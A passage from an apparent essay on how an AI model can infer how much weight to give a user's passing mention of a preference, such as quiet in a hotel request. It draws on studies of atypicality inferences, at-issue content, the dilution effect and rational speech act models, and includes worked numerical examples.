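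On this view, the assistant can infer from the remark about quiet that a weight of 0.2 is too low, but not that quiet is the user's top priority. Even at 0.3, which is enough to make hotel B win, quiet would weigh less than nearness or price, at 0.35 each.

However, the user was correcting what they expected the assistant to assume, and they may have been wrong about that. Someone used to booking sites that sort hotels by price might expect an assistant to ignore noise. They would then mention quiet even if they cared about it no more than the average traveller, in which case a weight of 0.2 would have been right.

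A mention might also show only what was on the user's mind. Someone whose neighbours held a party last night will think of noise before price. The studies by Bond and colleagues somewhat support this explanation, since students rated the objectives they had missed almost as highly in importance as the ones they had thought of. The students were trying to write complete lists, so the studies don't show how people choose a single criterion to volunteer, but they do suggest that whether an objective comes to mind is only loosely related to how important it is.

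The reason a user gives can help distinguish these explanations. "I'm a light sleeper" describes a lasting trait that many travellers don't have, so it suggests the default weight is wrong for this person. "I barely slept last night" fits a passing concern better, although the user might still be glad of a quiet room.

### What speakers choose to mention

Studies of ordinary speech suggest that people tend to mention what a hearer would not have assumed. In *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky examined nearly 2,000 different adjective-noun pairs in parents' speech to their children and found that the adjectives mostly described unusual features. People say "purple carrot" more readily than "orange carrot", although most carrots are orange.

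Parents of very young children were relatively more likely to mention typical features as well, perhaps because they couldn't assume the child knew what colour carrots are. Similarly, a user who doesn't know what an assistant takes for granted may state the obvious to be safe. As users get used to assistants that handle the basics well, their remarks may become better evidence of what is unusual about each user.

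Speakers can also reveal what they are comparing something with. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003), in *What a speaker's choice of frame reveals*, studied logically equivalent descriptions, such as "half full" and "half empty". People were more likely to call a cup half empty if it had started out full, and half full if it had started out empty. Listeners tended to guess the starting point accordingly, so the speaker's choice of description gave them information that was in neither description. In a hotel request, "somewhere quieter" would suggest that the user's last hotel was noisy, and an assistant that knew which hotel that was would have a useful standard of comparison.

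Because speakers select what to say, hearers have to keep track of both how common something is in the world and how likely a speaker is to report it. *Tell me something I don't know* (Reksnes, Rees and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction. For example, almost no travellers say they want a free room, though almost all of them do. In one of the paper's experiments, participants got to know two speakers, one of whom usually said more informative things. When participants completed the speakers' sentences, they gave that speaker more informative endings.

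Rohde, Hoek and colleagues (2022), in *This better be interesting*, found that people more strongly expect to hear something informative when a remark is unprompted than when someone has prompted it. The user mentioned quiet without being prompted, which is some reason to expect the remark to be informative.

### How readers react to the obvious

In *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) tested how people interpret a remark that seems to state the obvious. They wrote 24 short stories about everyday activities such as shopping. In one, John comes home with groceries and talks to his roommate Susan about his trip. Susan then tells their roommate Peter, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Nearly everyone who goes shopping pays, so Peter could have assumed that John did.

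Participants used a slider from "Never" (0) to "Always" (100) to estimate how often John usually pays when he goes shopping. For comparison, other participants estimated this after reading the story without Susan's remark. Kravtchenko and Demberg ran three experiments with 700 participants each, changing only how the speaker introduced the obvious fact.

| The remark | Average rating without it | Average rating with it | Fall |
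|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.79 | 72.37 | 13.42 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.71 | 73.84 | 10.87 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.59 | 80.30 | 5.29 |

All three falls were statistically significant. After reading that John had paid, people were less confident that he usually pays. Kravtchenko and Demberg call this an atypicality inference. The reader infers that something normally taken for granted is unusual in this case, because otherwise the speaker would have had no reason to mention it.

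Two controls support this explanation. In some versions, the story began by saying that John was usually broke and often didn't pay. Susan's remark was then news, and even with the exclamation mark it hardly changed the average rating, which went from 48 to 45.71. In others, Susan said that John "got some apples!", which shoppers may or may not do, and the rating for buying apples rose slightly, from 40.80 to 42.47. So neither the exclamation mark nor a mention alone was enough to lower the ratings. Also, the more predictable an act was, the more its rating tended to fall when a speaker mentioned it, while ratings for the rarest acts tended to rise.

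Applying this to the hotel request takes some care, because the experiments measured beliefs about people's habits rather than how much a criterion matters to them. By strict analogy with John, a user who says that quiet would be nice might not usually care about quiet. They might normally sleep well, for instance, but be giving a talk this time. Quiet would still matter more than usual on the trip the assistant has to book.

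When the user says "somewhere quiet would be nice", that is close to stating the obvious, so the assistant has to ask why anyone would bother to say it. "I'm a light sleeper" is informative even when taken literally, since many people are not, and it gives the assistant a reason to count quiet for more. The case for extra weight is therefore stronger for this user than for one who had written only "somewhere quiet would be nice".

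Kravtchenko and Demberg also did not find that a mention overturns what people already believe. Even when the remark ended with an exclamation mark, the average participant thought that John pays most of the time. Kravtchenko and Demberg avoid calling the result an implicature because participants were in effect overhearing a conversation, and nothing in the stories establishes that Susan meant to suggest anything about John's habits.

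### Emphasis and remarks made in passing

The exclamation mark and "Oh yeah, and" had about the same effect, and the plain sentence had less than half as much. Neither addition changes the literal meaning, but according to Kravtchenko and Demberg, both show that the speaker meant the hearer to notice the fact, which gives the hearer a reason to look for a point. Without such a sign, readers may attribute an obvious remark to clumsiness, or suppose that the speaker was leading up to something else, as in "He paid the cashier with euros instead of dollars."

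Later research casts doubt on whether a plain mention has this effect at all. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, ran a larger test with 450 sets of events and 575 participants. They replaced the stories with bare snippets of conversation, such as "Anahita thanked her boss. She meant it." Participants judged how likely it was that Anahita means it when she thanks her boss. Those who read the plain version rated this *more* likely than those who read only that she thanked her boss. Participants consistently inferred atypicality only when the speaker said, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!"

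Chi and colleagues suggest that the longer stories in the earlier research, which brought up people's habits, may have primed readers to look for unusual behaviour. If so, the 5-point fall for the plain sentence may not carry over to ordinary conversation. Without emphasis, people seem to treat a remark as simple evidence, reasoning that Anahita meant it this time, so she probably means it in general.

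An assistant should give a stated preference more weight whether it treats the remark as simple evidence or draws an atypicality inference from it. If a user mentions liking quiet, the assistant can take the remark at face value and become surer that the user likes quiet, or it can look for something unusual and conclude that the user needs quiet more than most people do. A plain remark, though, gives less support for a large increase in weight.

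A remark made in passing can still be prominent. People often use "Oh yeah, and" to introduce an afterthought, but in Kravtchenko and Demberg's experiments it had a much larger effect than a plain statement. A user who finishes a request and then adds "Oh, and I'm a light sleeper" has gone back to make sure the assistant knows. "A quiet hotel in Lisbon" mentions the same criterion in one unstressed word. Our user is somewhere in between. They gave quiet its own sentence and a reason, but softened it with "would be nice", which may just be politeness.

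Readers also drew atypicality inferences more often when these would expose something unflattering, such as that Anahita's thanks are usually insincere. Chi and colleagues call this snark. Users can be snarky with assistants too. "Somewhere quiet would be nice this time" is probably a complaint about the last hotel, so an assistant should give quiet more than a little extra weight.

Emphasis matters less for remarks that are trivial but not predictable. Rees, Reksnes and Rohde (2026), in *Why are you telling me this?*, had participants read comments by a girl called Suzy, such as "I saw that the library walls are blue", and asked whether things had been the same or different a few months earlier. People often answered "different", as if Suzy must have noticed a change. They did so more often when she described her own school than when she described the prime minister's office, which she had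 only visited on a trip. Adding "Hey, guess what" made no statistically significant difference.

Participants were also more likely to infer a change if they had read that Suzy was quiet and "isn't normally very chatty". By the same logic, an assistant should give more weight to a passing remark from someone who usually writes short requests than from someone who always tells it about their day.

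### How much people and remarks differ

An average fall of 13 points could mean that everyone became slightly less sure about John, or that some people changed their minds a great deal and others not at all. Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, found mostly the second pattern. They used the same 24 stories, with exclamation marks, and asked 193 people to explain each rating. Each participant read six stories with an obvious remark, in two sessions at least two weeks apart.

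In one story, David says he ran into Mary leaving a restaurant and adds, "She ate there!" Some readers worked out a reason for the remark, such as "Maybe she sometimes interviews people in restaurants." About 46 per cent of all explanations showed an atypicality inference, with an average rating of 52. Another 39 per cent described only what people normally do, with an average rating of 94. In a further 6 per cent, participants considered the inference but rejected it. One reasoned that Mary would probably want to eat because she would be tired after her interviews. These participants' ratings averaged 95, so no one could have told from the ratings alone that they had considered the inference.

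Most people were consistent. Eighty participants drew the inference in at least four of their six stories, and for them the remark lowered the average rating from 85 to 51. The rating barely changed, from 88 to 89, for the 51 who mostly did not draw it. The other 62 were inconsistent. People who did better on tests of reasoning were more likely to draw the inference, perhaps because they found it easier to think of a situation in which the remark would make sense. Participants gave their explanations after the ratings, so they may not have been thinking quite the same things while reading.

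This variation makes it harder to argue that a user *meant* quiet to get a lot of extra weight. On Grice's account, a speaker who implies something must be able to expect the hearer to work it out. If fewer than half of responses show the inference even after an exclamation mark, a user who badly needed quiet would be taking a risk by saying only that it would be nice. An assistant, like a human listener, can ask what the user meant.

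Remarks, like people, differ in how often they lead to an atypicality inference. Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, reanalysed the responses and noted that the share showing the inference ran from 15 per cent for one story to 71 per cent for another. They then built a computer model of the reader using ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. The simulated reader starts with the literal interpretation, finds that it makes the remark pointless, and tries other interpretations until one works or time runs out. This is close to the procedure Sperber and Wilson proposed, with a time limit added.

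The model correctly predicted whether a participant would draw the inference in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for a version that treated all people and stories alike. That leaves most of the variation unexplained. Still, Liu and Demberg observed that participants rarely drew the inference for some of the stories where it was hard to think of a reason for the unusual behaviour. In the hotel request, the user says that they sleep lightly, so an assistant doesn't have to imagine why quiet might matter more to them than to others.

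### Atypicality inferences in language models

Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg (2024) ran the first tests of language models on this task in *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner*. They gave the 24 stories to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, all now long out of date. None of the models significantly lowered its ratings after an obvious remark. The models often treated the remark as confirmation, on the grounds that if Mary ate at the restaurant, she must usually do so.

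GPT-4 did lower its ratings, from 96.2 to 84.1 on average, after the researchers showed it two worked examples of the inference. But when one of the two examples contained an ordinary, informative remark instead, GPT-4 no longer reliably distinguished obvious remarks from informative ones. Kurch and colleagues concluded that it had probably been copying the pattern of the examples.

They also tested the steps of the inference separately. When they told GPT-4 that a passage contained something redundant, it found the redundancy in all 24 stories. When they explained that the obvious remark must be news for some reason, it suggested unusual behaviour as a possible explanation in 20. So GPT-4 could carry out most of the steps, but an obvious remark didn't prompt it to start.

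Chi and colleagues tested five more recent families of models: GPT-5.4, Llama-3.1, Olmo-3, Qwen3 and Gemma-3. They used two sizes of each and up to three methods of getting an answer, for 28 combinations. After an emphatic remark, people judged typical events to be less typical of the person and unusual events to be more typical. Both effects were statistically significant in six of the 28 combinations, four of which were larger models that reasoned step by step before answering. Liu and Demberg used language models only as tools. GPT-5.2 suggested reasons for the unusual behaviour in each story, and GPT-J-6B estimated how plausible those reasons were.

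The main obstacle was now that many of the models disagreed with people about which events were typical. Chi and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 for both typical and unusual events (0.43 and 0.51). It was also the only one whose answers to a general question stayed the same more than 80 per cent of the time, for both kinds of event, when the researchers put the question into a conversation about named people. Models that agreed more with people about what is typical also made more of the inferences.

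These were judgements about other people's habits, and a model might do better or worse when carrying out a request. But an assistant learning from a mention faces the same difficulty, since it can recognise an unusual preference only if it has accurate information about what is usual. If it wrongly assumes that conference travellers don't mind noise, it will treat "somewhere quiet would be nice" as a highly unusual preference, and may send someone with ordinary tastes to hotel A.

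## When a mention should change little

An assistant that quietly gives a passing remark extra weight assumes that the user made it to influence the choice of hotel. But people also mention things to explain themselves, be polite, tell a story or think aloud. If our user's remark was incidental in this way, it may be a poor guide to how the hotels compare, and the default weights, under which hotel C wins, may be about right.

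### Other reasons for saying things

Critics of Grice have long pointed out that speakers have goals besides informing each other efficiently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes speakers who embellish a story to make it livelier, or pick a safe topic such as the weather to show goodwill. Two people walking through torrential rain may well remark on it, though neither learns anything about the weather or should conclude that the other cares unusually strongly about rain.

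A remark can also be relevant to the speaker but of little use to the hearer. Suppose the user had written, "The others are sharing a flat, but I'm a light sleeper, so can you find me a hotel?" The user is explaining why they need a hotel instead of sharing the flat, perhaps to avoid seeming unsociable. The assistant could carry out the request without the explanation.

A light sleeper will sleep badly above a bar whatever their reason for mentioning that they sleep lightly. A user may therefore reveal a preference without meaning to influence the choice of hotel. A mention should change little only if the user had some other purpose and the remark is also weak evidence about their preferences. It is weak evidence if people who need quiet and people who don't are about equally likely to make it, as is probably true of "My sister has a lovely quiet place near there."

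### What it means to mention something in passing

Linguists distinguish at-issue content, which a speaker presents as the main point of an utterance, from background content, which the speaker adds as an aside. Potts (2005), in *A preliminary case for conventional implicatures*, gives the example "Ed's claim, which is based on extensive research, is highly controversial." The speaker mainly wants to convey that the claim is controversial, and the relative clause helps the hearer interpret that controversy. Ed's supporters might conclude that it shouldn't deter them, while his critics might conclude that they need a better objection.

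Background content is no less certain than the main point. Potts notes that a speaker can cancel a conversational implicature but can't coherently deny a parenthetical relative clause they have just used. Background content is also usually new to the hearer. *What projects and why* (Simons, Tonhauser and colleagues, 2010) observes that it would be odd to follow "Bob and Carl are sledders" with "Bob, a sledder, ..." So an assistant can rely on what a user says in a parenthesis, but it shouldn't assume the user meant it to settle the choice.

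Simons and colleagues define content as at issue if, when it is turned into a yes-or-no question, either answer would help settle the question under discussion. In their example, someone asks a nutritionist what surprised her most about a class of young children, and she replies, "They didn't know that you can eat raw vegetables." Whether the children knew this is at issue because the answer helps identify what surprised her, while whether people can eat raw vegetables is background because the answer doesn't help.

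This test is too permissive on its own. Suppose someone asks a girl why she isn't inviting any boys from her class to a party, and she answers, "I don't like the boys in my class." Her answer implies that there are boys in the class. This implication passes the test, because having no boys in the class would explain the guest list, but nobody thinks she is offering the presence of boys as her reason. Simons and colleagues therefore add that the speaker must intend this content to address the question and must be able to expect the hearer to recognise that intention.

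Another test uses words such as "not" and "if", which usually affect only the main point. "Malena, who is Juan's friend, did not go to Caaguasu" denies the trip but not the friendship. Turning a sentence into a question has the same effect. Linguists say that content which is unaffected in this way "projects", and Simons and colleagues argue that it projects because it is not at issue.

Linguists have not agreed on a single definition of the main point. *Notions of at-issueness* compares three theories, one of which is based on what speakers are negotiating to accept as shared information. The question-based theory suits the hotel request best because it gives a usable definition of "in passing". A speaker mentions something in passing if they don't intend it to help answer the question under discussion. Simons and colleagues discuss only assertions and questions, but we can extend the idea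 to requests by taking the question to be "Which hotel should I stay in?"

### Four versions of the hotel request

The tests give different results depending on how and when the user brings up noise:

- A demand: "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for the conference. It must be quiet."
- A wish: "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for the conference. Somewhere quiet would be nice."
- A parenthesis: "Can you find me a hotel in Lisbon (I'm a light sleeper, by the way) for the conference?"
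- An earlier remark: three turns before asking for a hotel, the user wants help apologising to a colleague for a missed call, and explains, "I'm a light sleeper and next door had a party."

The demand is clearly at issue, because it is a sentence of its own and helps settle which hotel to book. But "must" sets a minimum and does not directly change a weight. If the lowest acceptable score for quiet is 5, hotel C is ruled out. Hotel B then beats hotel A by 7 to 4 at the default weights, so the assistant can obey the demand without raising the weight on quiet.

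The wish for quiet is also at issue. "Would be nice" makes the preference sound mild, but the user still put it forward for the assistant to act on. So the user did not mention quiet in passing in the linguist's sense, though most people would describe the remark that way. This counts against treating the preference as incidental in the original request, which also gives a reason for wanting quiet.

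The user's remark about being a light sleeper projects because whether they are one is not the question being asked, and the parenthesis marks it as background. Yet the remark would help settle which hotel to book. Simons and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone who is asked who is coming to dinner replies that she hasn't talked to Charles, who probably can't come, but has talked to Sally, who is coming. Both answers are in relative clauses, and the listener can easily use them. Simons and colleagues suggest that the speaker is answering an unspoken question about whom she has talked to and adding the rest along the way. An assistant should likewise use the remark about sleep, since the user has no other obvious reason for including it.

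The earlier remark is the clearest case of mentioning something in passing. The user made it when the question was how to apologise and nobody had mentioned hotels, so they can't have meant anything about which one to book. The assistant has still learned a fact about the user, but should treat it with some caution, because people making excuses have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who slept through their alarm after an ordinary party might call themselves a light sleeper.

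### Cues to how much a criterion matters

Several features of a message can help an assistant decide between the readings, though much of the evidence for them is only intuition.

| Cue | Example | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of necessity | "It must be quiet" | Sets a minimum | Meaning of the words |
| Words of mild preference | "Ideally", "would be nice" | Smaller increase in weight | Intuition |
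| Repetition | Mentioning quiet again after seeing a noisy hotel | Larger increase | Intuition |
| A reason | "I'm a light sleeper" | Larger increase if the reason is unusual and lasting | Indirect evidence from experiments on atypicality inferences |
| Position as a deliberate afterthought | "Oh, and I'm a light sleeper" | Larger increase | Indirect evidence from the same kind of experiment |
| Position in a parenthesis or relative clause | "(I'm a light sleeper)" | Smaller increase | Linguists' judgements about example sentences |
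| A stated trade-off | "I'd pay 40 euros more a night for it" | Fixes one weight relative to another | Meaning of the words, plus arithmetic |

None of these experiments measured how much weight a speaker wanted a criterion to have.

Politeness makes mild wording especially hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who tell their daughter that her performance "wasn't perfect" when they thought it was horrendous. Similarly, a user who dreads noise may write that quiet "would be nice" to avoid sounding demanding. An assistant can infer little from that phrase about how strong the preference is if the user softens every request, but it can infer more if the user writes "must" on other occasions.

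What a repeated mention means depends on what happened between the mentions. A user who mentions noise twice while telling a story about a bad holiday may just be telling the story. But if the assistant suggests hotel C and the user then says again that they sleep lightly, they are objecting to the suggestion.

A stated trade-off comes closest to giving the assistant a numerical weight, though few users state one precisely. Suppose that 10 euros a night changes a hotel's price score by one point, and that the user would pay up to 40 euros more a night to go from a 3 for quiet to a 7. Four points of quiet are then worth four points of price, so the two criteria have equal weight. If nearness counts as much as price, all three weights are one third, and hotel B scores 7, hotel C about 6.7 and hotel A 5.

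### How listeners treat irrelevant details

People are not good at setting aside details that don't matter, so an assistant shouldn't simply copy the way they listen. Psychologists have found that irrelevant details weaken the effect of relevant ones on people's judgements. They call this the dilution effect.

Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley showed in 1981 that useless information can make people's predictions more moderate. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) write that people in that work who learned that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made confident predictions about the student's grades. Predictions were more moderate, sometimes dramatically so, when people also learned something useless, such as how many plants the student kept.

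Tetlock and Boettger repeated the experiment with 160 undergraduates. Half expected to explain their impressions in a recorded interview afterwards, while the others knew their answers were confidential. Participants predicted the grades of a student called Robert and judged how likely a therapy patient called David was to be a child abuser. Some received only useful information, while others also read details such as that Robert played tennis a few times a month or that David liked to tell jokes. At least 80 per cent of the people in a preliminary test had judged each of these details to be of no value.

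The researchers told participants to predict the average if they felt they had no useful information. They then measured how far each prediction was from that average, which was 3.0 for grades and 6 on an 11-point scale for child abuse.

| Prediction | Interview expected? | Distance from average, useful information only | Distance from average, irrelevant details added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert's grades | No | 0.58 | 0.32 |
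| Robert's grades | Yes | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| David's likelihood of being an abuser | No | 2.35 | 1.45 |
| David's likelihood of being an abuser | Yes | 2.55 | 0.45 |

Irrelevant details moved every group's predictions towards the average, and the effect was larger among people who expected an interview. When the extra details were useful and pointed the same way, these participants made more extreme predictions than the others did, so caution alone doesn't explain the effect. They were trying to use every detail they were given. One took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and so of poor grades, while another took his occasional tennis as a sign of energy, and so of good grades.

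An assistant might fall into the same habit if it tries to show users that it has listened to every word. Because the weights sum to 1, giving weight to an irrelevant detail leaves less for the preferences that matter. Suppose a user mentions that their aunt's house has a tiled façade, and the assistant gives tiled façades a weight of 0.1. If it shrinks the other weights in proportion, nearness falls from 0.4 to 0.36, although the user hasn't suggested that a longer walk would be fine.

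### Is dilution a mistake?

Tetlock and Boettger suggested that the participants might have been reasoning sensibly. People normally leave out what is irrelevant, as Grice's maxim of Relation requires, so participants could assume that the researchers had mentioned Robert's tennis for a reason. If so, dilution should disappear when listeners have no grounds for that assumption.

Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, found that irrelevant information diluted people's judgements of products in the ordinary version of the task, but not when the researchers gave them reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed the data and found weak support at best for this conversational explanation. Kemmelmeier's own experiment with 224 participants and a meta-analysis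 of the available studies found no support for it. In the experiment, only people with a strong personal need for structure showed the effect. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the earlier research and described limits to the explanation based on need for structure.

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, attributed the details to witnesses to try to keep participants from treating them as the experimenter's own remarks. Participants read about a real assault case in Paris, with the names changed, and rated how likely the defendant, Siem, was to be guilty. The analysis covered 185 responses. In one group, a reliable witness reported that Siem had threatened the victim, and the average rating rose from 59 to 66 out of 100. Another group read the same testimony followed by an unreliable witness's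 remarks that Siem took long strides and wore bright clothes, and their average fell from 63 to 61. Dilution also appeared when the information was not attributed to anyone. The threats alone raised the average by 9 points, but the threats with the irrelevant remarks raised it by only 5.

In a second study, Madsen and colleagues asked 100 people to estimate how a jury would react. When the reliable witness reported the threats, estimates of guilt rose from 57 to 72, but adding the unreliable witness's irrelevant remarks lowered them to 64. When the unreliable witness reported the threats instead, estimates fell from 64 to 56, and adding the reliable witness's irrelevant remarks made no significant difference.

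These results count against the conversational explanation, but they don't rule it out. Someone still chose which testimony to put in a short summary of the case, and participants may have assumed that person had a reason. An unreliable witness might also make a reader doubt the whole prosecution.

Other explanations don't involve conversation. Nisbett and colleagues proposed that people judge by resemblance. A student who studies 3 hours a week sounds like someone with poor grades, but one who also plays tennis and keeps plants fits the stereotype less well. Peters and Rothbart's *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* supports a version of this idea, in which irrelevant details can weaken a judgement, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, depending on how typical they are of the category. *The Moral Dilution Effect*, which reports four studies with 2,585 participants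 in total, found that people judged both good and bad actors less extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant information. It also linked this to resemblance.

Dilution may even make judgements more accurate. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* describes an experiment with simple visual displays, for which the researchers could calculate the actual strength of the evidence. Participants judged useful and useless evidence accurately when they saw them together, but overestimated the useful evidence when they saw it alone, apparently because they guessed at the missing features.

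The conversational explanation can be useful to an assistant even if it doesn't account for the laboratory results. A psychologist may add useless details to a description on purpose, but a user writing a request has no such motive, so an assistant can reasonably start by assuming that a detail in the request is there to help. There is much less reason to assume this when the detail comes from a story, an apology or a conversation about something else.

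### Does a small weight ignore the user?

A user who says "I'm a light sleeper" might fairly object that an assistant that still books hotel C has ignored them. They bothered to mention it, and to them, a preference that didn't change the choice looks the same as one that was never considered.

One reply is that even a small increase in weight can decide between hotels that are about equal. Suppose the assistant finds a fourth hotel, D, which scores 5 for quiet, 9 for nearness and 7 for price. At the default weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, hotels C and D tie on 7.4. Raising the weight on quiet only to 0.22 and splitting the rest equally puts D ahead, by 7.34 to 7.29. The user gets a somewhat quieter hotel that is just as near and only slightly worse value.

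This works only if there is a hotel like D. With only the original three, C still beats B by 7.29 to 7, and the user gets a hotel that scores 3 for quiet. That is a good result for someone who mentioned light sleep as an excuse for missing a call, but a user who was too polite to say "must" gets three bad nights and no sign in the booking that the assistant considered noise.

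## Computing the weight with rational speech act models

A cooperative user could write "somewhere quiet would be nice" because quiet is all they care about, because it matters more to them than to most travellers, or just to explain why they want a hotel. Grice's maxims allow for all three reasons, so the assistant can't use them to tell which one applies.

Wayne Davis raises this as a general objection to Grice. On Grice's account, a speaker conversationally implicates something only if the hearer has to suppose that the speaker believes it in order to see the speaker as cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this condition determinacy, and Davis argues that it often fails because there are usually several ways to cooperate. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" could properly mean that they didn't eat them all, that they don't know whether they did, or, as an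 understatement, that they ate every one.

The philosopher Patrick Rysiew suggested a weaker condition, that the hearer need only find it likely that the speaker believes what they are taken to mean. Rational speech act (RSA) models in effect take up this suggestion and calculate how likely each reading is. They don't fully answer Davis, who had already pointed out that speakers can mean something the evidence doesn't favour over the alternatives. A listener who goes by probabilities will misunderstand a speaker who means something improbable. But an assistant choosing a hotel can tolerate occasional misunderstandings. It needs a good estimate of what the user cares about, which it can build from the probability of each reading.

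### A listener who reasons about a speaker

Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe RSA models as replacing Grice's maxims with the single principle that speakers choose words that help the listener and don't take too much effort. They illustrate it with three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only and one with neither. When a speaker who can mention either a hat or glasses, but not both, says, "My friend has glasses," people tend to pick the face with glasses only.

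The model reaches the same answer by calculating what the speaker would have said about each face. Because "glasses" literally fits two faces and "hat" fits only one, a speaker whose friend wears both would do better to say "hat". In the simplest version of the model, that speaker says "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" the rest, whereas a speaker whose friend wears only glasses always says "glasses". If the faces were equally likely to begin with, a listener who hears "glasses" should assign a 75 per cent probability to the face with only glasses.

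In general, let *s* be a state (one way things might be) and let *m* be a message. P(*s*) is the prior probability of the state. A vertical bar means "given", so L(*s* | *m*) is the probability a listener gives to *s* after hearing *m*.

The model starts with a literal listener, L₀, who rules out the states in which the message is false and otherwise keeps to the prior:

L₀(*s* | *m*) = P(*s*) ÷ (total prior probability of the states in which *m* is true), or 0 if *m* is false in *s*

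The speaker, S₁, wants this listener to arrive at the true state. The utility of a message, U, is how good a choice it is for that purpose:

U(*m*, *s*) = log L₀(*s* | *m*) − c(*m*)

Here c(*m*) is the cost of the message, such as the effort of typing it. The natural logarithm, log, is 0 when the literal listener becomes certain of the true state and falls without limit as the listener's probability for it approaches 0. A false message is therefore infinitely bad. The speaker chooses messages with these probabilities:

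S₁(*m* | *s*) = exp(λ × U(*m*, *s*)) ÷ (sum of exp(λ × U(*m′*, *s*)) over every available message *m′*)

Here exp raises *e*, about 2.718, to the given power, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. λ (lambda) stands for the speaker's rationality. When λ is 0, the speaker picks messages at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably they pick the best one.

Finally, the pragmatic listener, L₁, uses Bayes' rule to work back from the message to the state:

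L₁(*s* | *m*) = P(*s*) × S₁(*m* | *s*) ÷ (sum of P(*s′*) × S₁(*m* | *s′*) over every state *s′*)

In *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, Degen (2023) matches the parts of the model to Grice's maxims. The literal listener implements Quality by excluding states in which the utterance is false. The logarithm implements Quantity, and the cost term implements part of Manner. The main difference from Grice is that the model's listener ends up with degrees of belief, whereas the traditional derivation either yields an implicature or doesn't.

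### The hotel request in numbers

In a small version of the hotel example, suppose there are two possible states: the user cares only about quiet, or about both quiet and price. The user can send one of three messages: "quiet" (utterance cost 0), "quiet and cheap" (cost 1) or "quiet, price is no object" (cost 2). The first message is true in both states, the second only if price matters, and the third only if it doesn't.

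With rationality λ set to 1, exp(λ × U) equals the literal listener's probability times *e*^(−cost). Each longer message makes the literal listener certain, so "quiet and cheap" gets *e*⁻¹, or about 0.368, and "quiet, price is no object" gets *e*⁻², or about 0.135. The table shows the calculation for two priors.

| Step | Prior that price matters: 0.50 | Prior that price matters: 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
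| Literal listener's belief that price matters, after "quiet" | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Literal listener's belief that only quiet matters, after "quiet" | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chance that a user who cares about price says just "quiet" | 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.368) = 0.576 | 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.368) = 0.710 |
| Chance that a user who cares only about quiet says just "quiet" | 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.135) = 0.787 | 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.135) = 0.425 |
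| Pragmatic listener's belief that price matters, after "quiet" | (0.50 × 0.576) ÷ (0.50 × 0.576 + 0.50 × 0.787) = 0.42 | (0.90 × 0.710) ÷ (0.90 × 0.710 + 0.10 × 0.425) = 0.94 |

When the prior is 0.50, hearing only "quiet" lowers the probability that the user cares about price. This mild version of the exhaustive reading arises because "and cheap" takes less effort to add than "price is no object". Both kinds of user would like to be more specific, but one who cares about price is more likely to have done so.

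When the prior is 0.90, the same word makes it more likely that price matters. The listener already assumes that the user cares about price, so a user who does can just say "quiet". A user who cares only about quiet has a strong reason to add "price is no object", because a listener who hears just "quiet" will almost certainly misunderstand them. The absence of that phrase is therefore evidence against the exhaustive reading.

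Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, prove exactly when the direction reverses. Belief that price matters rises instead of falling if the logarithm of its prior odds (the prior divided by one minus the prior) is greater than the difference in cost between the two longer messages. That difference is 1 here, so the odds must exceed *e* to 1, which means a prior above about 0.73. Cremers and colleagues call the rise anti-exhaustivity, because the listener takes a sentence such as "Mary came" to convey that Mary and Peter both came.

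To choose a hotel, the assistant must turn the probability into a weight. It can average the weights across the two states, which ranks the hotels the same way as averaging their totals. Suppose a user who cares only about quiet has the exhaustive weights 1, 0 and 0, and a user who also cares about price has the salient weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the probability that price matters is *p*, the average weight on quiet is 1 − 0.5*p*. This is 0.79 when *p* is 0.42, which favours hotel A, and 0.53 when *p* is 0.94, which favours hotel B.

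The choice changes from A to B when *p* passes 0.8. In both columns of the table, the prior was on the same side of 0.8 as the final belief, so the prior determined which hotel the assistant would book. The user's wording moved the belief by only a few points. An assistant with a poor estimate of how many travellers care about price won't get the weight right by modelling the speaker more carefully.

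### Testing the reversal

Suppose Mary and Peter usually go out together, and someone asks which friends came to a party. Cremers and colleagues think it very unlikely that anyone would answer "Mary" to convey that both came. They tested this on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay.

Participants read that Alex could buy just a sandwich for lunch or a deal that also included soup. The deal's price varied between participants, from $12, which made the soup free, to $19, which saved a dollar, so that some would have more reason than others to expect Alex to take the soup. Participants first calculated the discount as an attention check. They then gave their own prior by using a slider to say how likely Alex was to order the soup, given that she ordered the sandwich.

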